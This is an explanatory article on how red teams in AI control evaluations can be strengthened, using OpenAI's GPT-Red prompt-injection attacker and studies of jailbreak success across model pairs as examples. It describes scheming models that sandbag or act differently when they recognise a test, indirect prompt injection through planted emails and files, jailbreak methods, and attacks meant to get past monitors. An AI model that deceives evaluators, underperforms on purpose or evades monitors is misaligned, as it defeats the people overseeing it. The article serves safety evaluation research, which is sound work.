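# Strengthening red teams in AI control evaluations: AI assistance, extra affordances, search budgets and safety margins

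## Why a control evaluation is only as good as its red team

A control evaluation tests whether the safety measures around an AI model would hold if the model were trying to defeat them. It comes from AI control, a branch of AI safety research that makes the pessimistic assumption that training may leave a model with goals its developers do not want, and that the model may hide this from them. Researchers call such a model a scheming model. Control evaluators assume that a particular model might be scheming, without trying to settle whether it is, and ask whether the safeguards would prevent serious harm anyway.

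Most of the safeguards are familiar from other kinds of security. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions monitoring the model's reasoning, requiring human approval for consequential actions, limiting access to sensitive resources, and being able to shut down a deployment. In this field, a monitor is a model or person that reviews an AI's actions and flags suspicious ones.

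A control evaluation is a game between a blue team, which builds the safeguards, and a red team, which plays the attacker. *Next Steps for Control Safety Cases*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the steps. The blue team first chooses its safeguards and writes them down. The red team then turns an AI model into an adversary by prompting it, training it further or using any other method that works. Finally, the evaluators run the hostile model against the safeguards, either in a mock environment or in the company's real code. If the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, the developer has some evidence that a scheming model could not either.

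*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI control nonprofit Redwood Research, divides a control evaluation into four steps and illustrates them with a study of backdoors, hidden flaws in software that let an intruder in later. The researchers first chose a measure of risk based on the number of backdoors a model inserts into a developer's code over a whole deployment. They then built a stand-in task in which the model works on software problems and tries to insert backdoors while monitoring and other safeguards operate. Next, a red team prompted the model to carry out promising attacks. Finally, the researchers used the results, along with statistics and some game theory, to estimate how many backdoors a real deployment might contain. They meant the estimate to be conservative, but it depends on the attacks the red team came up with. If those attacks had been weak,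 the estimate would have been too low, and more careful statistics could not have corrected it.

### Why the suspect model cannot simply do its worst

A scheming model that is instructed to attack has a reason to sandbag, which means to underperform deliberately in a test. Redwood Research compares it to a prisoner whose warden invites him to try to escape so that the warden can see how clever he is. A sensible prisoner would not try very hard. This is a reason to use a red team, even though instructing the suspect model to attack would take less work.

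When Redwood Research wrote the post, it judged that language models were barely capable of this kind of reasoning and probably could not do it reliably. That judgement is now dated. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes frontier models that recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. In one case, the evaluation firm Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 remarked so often on being in a test that the firm's evaluations could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on purpose, but an evaluator who relies on the model's best effort needs some reason to think it gave one, and that reason is harder to find when the model can tell it is being tested.

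Models also underperform without any plan to deceive. For example, Redwood Research notes that a model may keep an aversion to harmful tasks even after its developers have trained it to help with everything. It may also imitate how a person would reply to an unusual instruction instead of working out how best to carry it out. Either habit would lower the model's score as an attacker but might not persist in deployment.

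### The stand-in and the adversary it replaces

In Redwood Research's account, evaluators therefore replace the untrusted model in the test with a bounding adversary, a stand-in attacker at least as dangerous as the model. If the safeguards hold against the stand-in, and the stand-in is in fact at least as dangerous as the untrusted model, then the safeguards also hold against the untrusted model.

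Passing a control evaluation shows that the safeguards stopped the red team, which stands in for an AI model trying to cause harm. It doesn't show that the red team was as dangerous as the model could be, so the evaluator has to argue for that separately. Without that argument, the safeguards may have passed only because the red team was weak.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The bank might give them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears someone who would persuade an employee to open the door. A team equipped for the wrong threat may find nothing and leave the bank with a false sense of security. Control evaluators also have to consider that the real attacker, an AI model, may be more skilled than the red team.

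*Extending control evaluations to non-scheming threats*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes the usual arrangement, in which the red team replaces only the untrusted models and the evaluators treat trusted models, often including the monitor, as reliable tools. A model counts as trusted here if its behaviour in the evaluation represents its behaviour in deployment in every respect that matters for safety. Even a mediocre monitor can meet that standard, because its mistakes will show up in the test as they would in use.

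Making the stand-in strong enough requires elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get the best performance a model is capable of. Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, although the techniques overlap.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a hostile person could do with a model. The red team stands in for that person, and the evaluator can check whether it is a suitable stand-in by comparing their labour and skill. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled individually, so the terrorists would probably fail at anything the contractors fail at. The same 100 people could not stand in for everyone who experiments with openly published models.

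Control evaluations need generalization-bounding elicitation, which limits what the model itself might do once something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour that the tests did not show. Comparing labour and skill does not work here because the adversary is a model whose abilities are uncertain, and there is no workforce to count. The bound applies only to a fixed model in a fixed setting, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation as tools and training methods improve.

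Researchers disagree about whether anyone can currently establish such a bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by people: if evaluators are better than the attackers at getting harmful work out of a model, the evaluators' failure is informative. They allow no exception for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester discovered. Redwood Research is less pessimistic and treats the effectiveness of elicitation as "a messy empirical question". A control evaluator has a narrower job than the one Barnett and Thiergart consider impossible, because she only needs to bound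 the harm a model could do despite particular safeguards in a particular deployment. Their objection still applies to the most important part of that job, which is showing that the attacker was good enough.

A red team can also be too strong. *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, makes the red team's affordances, meaning anything it is allowed to know, use or do, part of the test's design. According to UK AISI's summary of the paper, earlier control research aimed at safeguards that could withstand the best attacks known to humans. Near-term models were unlikely to attack that well, so developers were paying for protection they did not yet need. This is a fair point about cost, but it depends on models remaining less capable than the people who test them. The same summary concedes that existing control methods would not suffice for models whose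 scheming ability far exceeds that of humans. Casper and Mindermann, writing later, describe frontier models as increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. As models improve, red teams are more likely to be too weak than too strong.

### Where a human red team falls short

A control evaluation tests only the strategies its red team thinks of, and a human red team can miss the best ones because models often work differently from people. Redwood Research points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks attempted by both human experts and AI agents, where the agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the humans did. Someone writing a plan for such an agent would probably have written one suited to a human and got a worse result. RE-Bench did not involve attacks, so the example shows only that good strategies for models can be hard for people to guess.

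The red team may also have a good plan but fail to get the model to execute it well. The difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do is called the elicitation gap, and it can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes exploiting buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. Another project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding (the tools and surrounding program through which a model works), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt. GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, but the improvement came from the testers' scaffolding. The size of the improvement does not carry over to control evaluations, because no monitor was watching, and a model that can do a task may still be unable to do it unnoticed.

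The result also depends on how many attacks the red team tries. In the same example, success rose from 71% to 100% once the testers allowed several attempts. Human red teams work on a small scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that two people had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, but more people or more time might have found others. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as of the other. A team that budgeted for the easier model would have stopped far too early on the harder one and reported that its safeguards worked. That comparison concerns human misuse, but a control evaluator with a fixed budget can make the same mistake.

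The proposed remedies address different parts of this:

- AI attackers, such as the one OpenAI describes in *GPT-Red* (2026), can supply strategies that people miss and run many more attacks than people can.
- Extra affordances, such as a description of the defence or a private place to plan, mainly help the red team choose better strategies.
- Further training of the attacking model, or changes to its internal weights, are meant to narrow the elicitation gap.
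- A larger search budget, meaning more tokens, attempts or money spent looking for a successful attack, deals with the small number of attempts. It helps with strategy only if some of the extra attempts are new in kind.
- A safety margin is an allowance added to the measured result for capability the test may have missed. It leaves the attacker as weak as before and changes the conclusion that the evaluator draws.

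Evaluators have begun to automate the attacks in control evaluations. Casper and Mindermann report that developers now use their own models to automate safety evaluation, and UK AISI links its automated attack techniques to plans for stronger red teaming of monitors. CSET, however, doubted that generative AI had the creativity red teaming requires, after surveying 23 red-teaming resources and related tools.

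### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose a red team launches 300 attacks and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attack independently has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the red team would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1%.

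A 1% attack success rate is less reassuring the more often the model can try. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The model may get far fewer attempts if the safeguards end the deployment at the first one they detect. A reported attack success rate therefore needs to state whether it is the share of attempts that succeed or the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, because the two can differ greatly for the same attacker.

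A more serious limit is that the calculation covers only attacks drawn in the same way as the 300, not strategies nobody tried. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this is a general problem with evaluations. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard set correctly will do about as well on other questions from that set, but real-world problems don't come from the set. An adversary makes this problem worse because it chooses which attacks to use.

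Suppose one attack strategy always works, but the red team tries it in only one of every 200 attacks on average. The chance that it never comes up in 300 attempts is 0.995^300, or about 22%. In that case the evaluator reports a success rate below 1%, which is correct for this red team, whose true rate is 0.5%. But a scheming model that finds the strategy and uses it every time will succeed every time. The deployment's safety depends on the best strategy available to the model, and the evaluator measured only an average over the red team's strategies.

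Repetition can also make a sample look larger than it is. If the 300 attempts consist of three strategies tried 100 times each, the 95% bound for any one of them is about 3%, and the attempts give no bound for a fourth strategy. In November 2026, UK AISI announced a case study on how the choice of attack policies can make monitor evaluations misleading.

### Measuring how much of the gap a remedy closes

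Let U be the attack success rate of the unaided red team and A the rate of the same team with a remedy, such as an AI assistant or a larger budget. Let T be the rate that the real adversary would reach against the same safeguards in the same scenarios. All are percentages. The share of the gap that the remedy closes is then

(A − U) / (T − U).

A true bounding adversary has an A at least as large as T, so the share is 100% or more. A share above 100% means the evaluator has overestimated the danger, which may waste money on safeguards but does not hide a failure.

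The trouble is T. If anyone could measure the success rate of a real scheming model, there would be no need for a stand-in. It does have a ceiling, since no attacker succeeds more than 100% of the time. If T is at least A, the share is smallest when T is at that ceiling, which gives a guaranteed minimum:

share closed ≥ (A − U) / (100 − U).

Suppose the unaided team succeeds in 10% of scenarios and the aided team in 80%. The remedy has then closed at least 70/90, or 78%, of the gap between the unaided team and the real adversary, whatever that adversary can do. If the rates are instead 1% and 4%, the remedy has quadrupled the success rate, but the minimum is only 3/99, or 3%. These results are consistent with the remedy closing the whole gap, if the real adversary would also reach 4%, or about 6% of it, if the adversary would reach 50%.

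So the measure is least informative when a defence appears to hold, which is when a developer would most like to rely on it. U and A will both be low if the defence is sound, but also if both red teams are inadequate. Both figures should at least come from a held-out test, using tasks or opponents that were not used to develop the attacker, because an attacker tuned to the test set will inflate A without being any more dangerous elsewhere.

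In some experiments, researchers can hide a known ability inside a model and then check how much of it an evaluator recovers. This gives them a known value in place of T, though for a skill rather than an attack on safeguards. A contest between human and AI attackers yields values for U and A but leaves T unknown.

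## An AI attacker compared with human red-teamers: OpenAI's GPT-Red

OpenAI has published the best-documented comparison of human and AI attackers. In July 2026 the company described GPT-Red, a model it had trained to attack other models, and compared its results with those of people who had attacked the same target in a public competition. In the formula above, the people's results give U and GPT-Red's give A, although GPT-Red replaced the human attackers rather than assisting them.

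GPT-Red specialises in prompt injection, planting text in something a model will read so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The attacker can type the text into a conversation (direct injection) or hide it in an email, web page or file that an AI agent opens while working for someone else (indirect injection). In both cases the attacker is an outsider tricking a model, so GPT-Red does not act as a scheming model. OpenAI's tests are still useful here because they help to separate the contributions of a general-purpose model, feedback from the target and special training.

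### Training against opponents that learn

OpenAI began with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The training used roughly as much computing power as the same stage of a recent production model. According to the *GPT-Red* preprint, each round goes as follows:

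1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender model to carry it out. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
2. GPT-Red sees part of the defender's work, usually the latest message from the user and the one tool output or file that GPT-Red may alter.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final attack.
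4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack into the defender's task, and the defender carries on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The program then updates both models.

Without the rule about invalid attacks, GPT-Red could have earned rewards by changing things that no real attacker controls. An outsider might control one page among the search results, for example, but not the search tool itself. Control evaluators need a similar rule, because if an attack relies on access the deployed model would lack, it raises the measured success rate without revealing a weakness in the deployment.

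Because the defenders learn at the same time, the attacker cannot keep winning with the same strategy. In smaller experiments, OpenAI saw the attacker's success rate dip when a defender learned to resist one strategy and recover once the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker also did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker kept its ability to beat old opponents as it adapted to new ones.

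OpenAI also tried training the attacker alone. It became good at beating the defender it trained against but did worse against held-out defenders, and it was more likely to rely on one style of attack. The preprint gives no figures for this comparison.

Even when both sides learned, training against a single defender often led the attacker to settle on one narrow class of attack. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a similar problem in earlier automated attackers, which tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. For GPT-Red, OpenAI used many defenders robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single strategy would beat them all. To check the effect, the researchers trained an early version against nine defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed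 to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

### Refining one attack or making many separate tries

In step 3, GPT-Red can learn from its failures before it submits anything. To test how much this matters, OpenAI had a model try to make a GPT-5-series defender break an instruction from its developer. The attacking model does not refuse harmful requests and had no special training as an attacker. It had a fixed number of queries to the defender, which it used either for independent attempts or for a sequence of attempts in which it saw each result before writing the next.

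The attack success rate here was the share of test problems in which at least one attack worked. It rose with the number of queries under both methods, but it was higher for the same number of queries when the attacker worked in sequence, most clearly when there were many queries. This makes sense because independent tries all draw on the same set of ideas, so the attacker remains unlikely to try a strategy it rarely thinks of. But an attacker that has seen what failed can move towards strategies it would seldom have chosen at the start. GPT-Red sometimes combines the two methods by writing a program that tests many variations at once and then building on the best of them.

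When attempts build on one another, a control evaluator gets a stronger attacker but a less precise measurement of it. The calculation for 300 failed attempts assumed that the attempts were independent, which is no longer true. If a red team divides the same 300 attempts into 30 separate sequences of ten and every sequence fails, the evaluator has 30 independent results. The 95% upper bound is then about 10% per sequence, compared with 1% per attempt before, and the evaluator needs more sequences to recover the precision.

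### The contest with human red-teamers

The human results come from a competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of one email in the inbox. An attack normally counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message to the user showed no sign of it.

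OpenAI built an internal copy of this arena and had AI attackers target GPT-5.1, one of the 13 models. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.1 was apparently also new to GPT-Red, since the preprint lists GPT versions through GPT-5.2 as held out. However, GPT-5.1 belongs to the same family as the models GPT-Red trained against.

In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* post, GPT-Red did best, succeeding in 84% of scenarios compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the defender. Letting it query the defender raised its success substantially.

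The general-purpose model alone therefore closed almost none of the gap. The first improvement came from feedback, because only the model's access to the defender had changed. The rest came from training. Training made GPT-Red query the defender more often, but GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries. OpenAI found a similar pattern when both models tried to extract data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

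If the real adversary would do at least as well as GPT-Red, the guaranteed minimum share of the gap closed is

(84 − 13) / (100 − 13) ≈ 82%.

That would be a very good result for any remedy. It applies only to this arena and this target, and only if the 13% fairly measures what people can do.

### What the 13% measures

OpenAI's post presents both figures as shares of scenarios, while the preprint describes them as average attack success rates. The human figure does not match the competition's results under either definition.

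After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues compiled a collection of successful attacks, with at most nine for each pairing of a model and a scenario. It contains 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so people must have succeeded against GPT-5.1 in at least 13. GPT-5.1 faced at most 37 scenarios, so people succeeded in at least 35% of them, which means 13% can't be the share of scenarios they broke. It can't be the share of human attempts that succeeded either, because only 8.5% of attempts worked on even the most vulnerable of the 13 models.

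OpenAI may have arrived at 13% by replaying old attacks. The preprint says the researchers took scenarios with human-written attacks and removed each attack so that a model could write a new one. If the 13% is the average success rate of the original attacks against GPT-5.1, OpenAI compared attacks tailored to GPT-5.1 with attacks mostly tailored to other models. Only 109 of the 2,679 attacks in the published collection came from successes against GPT-5.1.

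If people broke 35% of the scenarios, the guaranteed minimum falls to (84 − 35) / (100 − 35), or about 75%. It would be lower if they broke more than 13 scenarios, but it stays above half as long as they broke fewer than 68% of them. GPT-Red's advantage therefore probably remains after this correction, though it is smaller than "84% against 13%" suggests.

The human participants and GPT-Red also worked under different conditions. The competition lasted three weeks, but GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves and received fewer attempts than any other model. People could not choose to concentrate on it, because the organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different set of labels, whereas GPT-Red had one known target at a time. The participants' skill varied, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. A professional red team would probably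 resemble those 50 more than the participants as a whole.

The humans also had advantages. They shared a $40,000 prize pool, saw the agent's reply to each attempt and could revise an attack before submitting it for judging. GPT-5.5 matched their score with one attack and no feedback. This is either a strong result for GPT-5.5 or another sign that the 13% understates what the humans achieved.

A fair comparison also needs the same definition of success for both sides. In an earlier comparison of human and automated attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the human competitors had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while the automated attacks only had to complete the attacker's. Humans could score lower under those rules without being less skilled. OpenAI's comparison has the same weakness if its copy of the arena relaxed the requirement to leave no sign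 of the attack. The competition organisers had also turned off GPT-5.1's extended reasoning, so if OpenAI left it on, GPT-Red faced a different and possibly harder target.

### When the defender has trained on the attacker

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train a new production model, GPT-5.6, and had GPT-Red attack it in the copied arena. GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%. OpenAI reports no new human contest against GPT-5.6, but it replayed the old human attacks, and none of them worked once a person had corrected one grading error. With U at 0% and A at 4%, the guaranteed minimum is

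(4 − 0) / (100 − 0) = 4%.

GPT-Red is the same attacker that closed most of the gap against GPT-5.1, but the bound has shrunk almost to zero, as it does whenever both rates are low. Old human attacks don't help much here, because people attacking GPT-5.6 would write new ones.

There is reason to suspect that another attacker would do better, because GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red. As a precaution, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, tested it on the stronger half, and kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of the training. In these tests GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks, and 89% at best, so at least 11% appeared to succeed in each test, though OpenAI notes that some of its tests contain grading errors. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5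 and less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. For direct injections, OpenAI's post gives a failure rate of only 0.05% for GPT-5.6. The GPT-5.6 figures all involve the same attacker, and they differ mainly because OpenAI chose the attacks and scenarios in different ways.

A similar problem arises when a developer uses a red team's attacks to improve a monitor and then reports that the same red team now fails. The result shows only that the monitor resists that red team. A second red team whose attacks weren't used to improve the monitor would provide a better test.

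The 4% is also an average over attempts, while OpenAI's post described the 84% as a share of scenarios. These two measures can differ widely. In the human competition, people succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but broke 35% of its scenarios. An attacker that succeeds in 4% of attempts on GPT-5.6 could therefore break a much larger share of scenarios if it kept trying.

The success rate over many attempts is hard to calculate from the rate for a single attempt, so an evaluator who wants to know the rate after 100 attempts has to make 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which attackers got past Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate would have reached about 38% with ten attempts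 and 99% with 100. The measured rates were lower, evidently because some targets give way quickly while others resist however often the attacker tries.

### What GPT-Red may miss

OpenAI warns in the preprint that humans may find new scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. The arena could not test for this because it fixed the scenario, the harmful goal and the place where the attacker could insert text. A persistent attacker can do very well within those limits by finding the right wording, but a human expert may contribute more by noticing that the test should cover other scenarios, goals or insertion points.

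GPT-Red found at least one class of attack that OpenAI's researchers had not seen before. A separate team of researchers found a very similar one at about the same time at a hackathon, according to MIT Technology Review, so people could find it too. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-Red has continued to produce surprises, including self-replicating injections in simulated environments. GPT-Red can therefore find new classes of attack, but a list of its discoveries cannot show how many it missed.

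GPT-Red also had less training on multi-turn attacks, attacks that use images and attempts to get past a model's refusals. MIT Technology Review describes it as weak at back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers would find easy. People still find attacks that it misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it a human attack and asks for all the variations. This is closer to AI assistance than the contest was, and it uses the strengths of both, since the person supplies a new idea and the model searches for variations on it. OpenAI has not published a success rate for such a mixed team, the figure a control evaluator would most want.

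No outside group has replicated the comparison. OpenAI trained the attacker, built the copy of the arena, ran the contest and sells the models that GPT-Red helped to improve. Other researchers cannot run GPT-Red themselves, because OpenAI plans to keep it private so that criminals can't use it. The human data has had more scrutiny. NIST, the US standards agency, says its AI centre analysed the data with Gray Swan, UK AISI and several AI companies. Gray Swan has also run further rounds of the human arena, through August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. An independent body could enter GPT-Red in a future round, under the same rules and against the same models as the human competitors, without OpenAI releasing it.

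### From prompt injection to control evaluations

GPT-Red's training depends on scoring very many attacks automatically. This is fairly easy for prompt injection, because a program can often check whether the agent ran a particular command or sent a particular file. Some control evaluations have equally clear goals, such as inserting a backdoor that a test can trigger, but others do not. To detect whether a model has quietly spoiled a piece of research, for example, the scorer has to tell sabotage from an honest mistake, and an attacker trained on an unreliable score will learn to exploit the scorer. Even with simple tasks, OpenAI found that some of its trained attackers specialised in short inputs that exploited ambiguities in the task or the scoring code.

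The scenarios are also short. In the human arena, the agent had only one turn, though it could use several tools during it. A scheming model in a real deployment might carry out thousands of actions and would have to decide which of them, if any, to use for an attack, while avoiding suspicion the rest of the time. GPT-Red's reward depended on one final attack and it was not penalized for failed drafts, whereas a scheming model might lose its access after the first failure.

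The contest also did not include the safeguards that a control evaluation is supposed to test. The organisers of the human competition asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models, and OpenAI tested GPT-Red without system-level protections. The rule that the agent's final message must reveal nothing is a little like having to get past a monitor, but a real monitor may also read the agent's actions and reasoning, which leaves the attacker with much more to hide. For all these reasons, neither the 82% figure nor the 75% figure should be used to estimate how much an AI attacker would improve a control evaluation.

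The findings about feedback and training are more likely to carry over to control evaluations, because they concern how an attacker improves and depend less on what it attacks. A control evaluator could let the red team's model practise against a copy of the monitor and train it on the results. A real scheming model would probably have no such opportunity, so the red team's model might be the stronger attacker. That is acceptable when the red team is meant to set an upper bound on what a scheming model could do, and the extra strength helps make up for strategies the red team failed to think of.

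Overfitting would then matter in a slightly different way. An attacker that specialises in one monitor is useful if the evaluator only wants to know whether that monitor will withstand attacks. Overfitting causes problems when the developer replaces the monitor and reuses the attacker, or when the attacker settles on a mediocre strategy and stops looking for a better one.

Results from the human competition suggest that a red team that has to practise on a substitute for the real monitor should choose a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

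## How attack success depends on the attacker's capability: a study of 600 model pairs

OpenAI compared one AI attacker with one group of people. An evaluator choosing a model to play the attacker needs to know more generally how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's capability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this with more than 600 pairs of models, with one model attacking and the other defending.

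The attacks were jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The researchers took the first 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection for testing refusals. For each request, the attacking model wrote prompts to the target using four automated methods, including PAIR and Crescendo, modelled on how human red-teamers work. The attacker had up to 25 attempts, and the attack success rate is the share of the 50 requests for which at least one attempt worked.

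The researchers compared the models' capabilities using MMLU-Pro, which Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* page describes as 12,000 graduate-level questions with ten possible answers each, across 14 subjects. A model that guesses would score about 0.10, and a perfect score is 1.

Before the test, the researchers further trained each of the 22 attacking models to stop refusing harmful requests. Otherwise, a capable model that refused to take part would have looked like a weak attacker.

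### The capability gap

More capable models were better attackers. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, though the paper gives the correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

Panfilov and colleagues combined the two findings in one equation, which they fitted separately to each target:

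logit(attack success rate) = k × gap + b

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Using logits keeps the predicted success rate between 0% and 100%. It also gives more weight to differences near the top of the benchmark, so going from 0.90 to 0.95 is nearly four times as large a step as going from 0.50 to 0.55. The number b sets the success rate of an attacker exactly as capable as the target, and k sets how quickly success changes as the gap widens.

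Take Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, as the target. It scored 0.41, and the fitted values were k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. For an attacker that scores 0.62, the calculation is:

gap = 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85

logit(attack success rate) = 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 ≈ 0.81

A logit of 0.81 corresponds to a success rate of about 69%. The same calculation for other attackers gives the following predictions:

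| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Gap | Predicted success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | −0.96 | 14% |
| 0.41 | 0 | 39% |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | 69% |

An evaluator using the weakest of these attackers would judge the same Llama-3.1-8B model much more favourably than an evaluator using the strongest would.

Early Llama models don't fit the pattern, so a general capability score can be a poor guide to a particular model. The score also doesn't account for specialised training, such as the training that made GPT-Red a better attacker than GPT-5.5. Panfilov and colleagues first called their paper *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), then changed "laws" to "trends" when they revised it in February 2026. "Trends" is more accurate because the curves were fitted to one set of models on one benchmark.

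### The forecast for human red-teamers

The researchers also used the equation to predict how well human red-teamers would do, modelling them as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. This attacker would succeed about 96% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. But as new models score above 0.898, the gap turns negative and the predicted success rate falls, so Panfilov and colleagues expect human red-teamers to become less effective against future models.

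By 1 September 2026, at least seven models had passed that score on the *MMLU Pro* (2026) leaderboard run by Vals AI, which also supplied the paper's scores for closed models. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 92.38%, followed by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and four Gemini models, the earliest of which was Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. The margin is small enough that it matters who runs the test. In Artificial Analysis' runs, the highest score is 89.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which is level with the assumed human. The newer Claude models are not in its top three.

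If a target scored 92.38% and had the same k and b as Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted human success rate would be 29%. This is only an illustration, because each target has its own k and b, and a developer that improves its model's refusals would presumably lower b.

The prediction also depends heavily on the human score, for which the paper gives no source. If the human red-teamer scored 0.80 instead of 0.898, the predicted 29% would fall to 12%. Few individuals could answer 90% of graduate-level questions correctly in 14 subjects, so 0.898 seems to fit a panel of specialists better than one person. But someone who knows little chemistry or law may still be very good at manipulating a model. People can also learn from one another and use AI tools, so there is no strong reason to treat their ability as fixed.

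Gray Swan's human competition provides a rough check. People broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, and Artificial Analysis gives that model 89.5% with reasoning switched on, almost the same as the score assumed for a human. People were therefore still effective against a target at about their assumed level. But the competition pooled the efforts of hundreds of people and tested prompt injection, so it is weak evidence of one person's chance of a successful jailbreak.

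UK AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort against the newer of two models. This fits the forecast, but better safety training would explain it equally well. The study's comparison of targets has the same problem, because developers have improved their models' safeguards while making the models more capable. If the more capable targets were also better defended, their defences may account for some of the fall in success that the study links to capability.

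The forecast will also become harder to test with MMLU-Pro. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro* page lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them well. A future model could be much more capable but score only a point or two higher, so the equation's input would miss most of the improvement.

### A fixed defence and a stronger attacker

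In the human forecast, the target improves while the attacker stays the same. In a control evaluation, the blue team has usually settled on its safeguards, but the real attacker may be more capable than the red team. The finding that stronger attackers succeed more often against the same target is therefore the one that matters for the evaluator. It is also better supported than the forecast, because all attackers on a given target face the same safety training, so that training cannot explain why some do better.

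For a fixed target, the equation can be simplified. Subtracting the prediction for a weak attacker from the prediction for a strong one removes both b and the target's score:

logit(strong attacker's success) − logit(weak attacker's success) = k × [logit(strong attacker's score) − logit(weak attacker's score)]

This is convenient for control evaluations, because a set of safeguards that includes a monitor, access limits and human approval has no MMLU-Pro score. The evaluator needs only the attackers' scores and a value for k.

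Suppose a red team uses a model that scores 0.21 and succeeds in 1% of scenarios, while the untrusted model scores 0.62. If k were 1.45, as it was for Llama-3.1-8B, the untrusted model would succeed in about 12% of scenarios. A developer might accept a 1% success rate but reject a 12% one.

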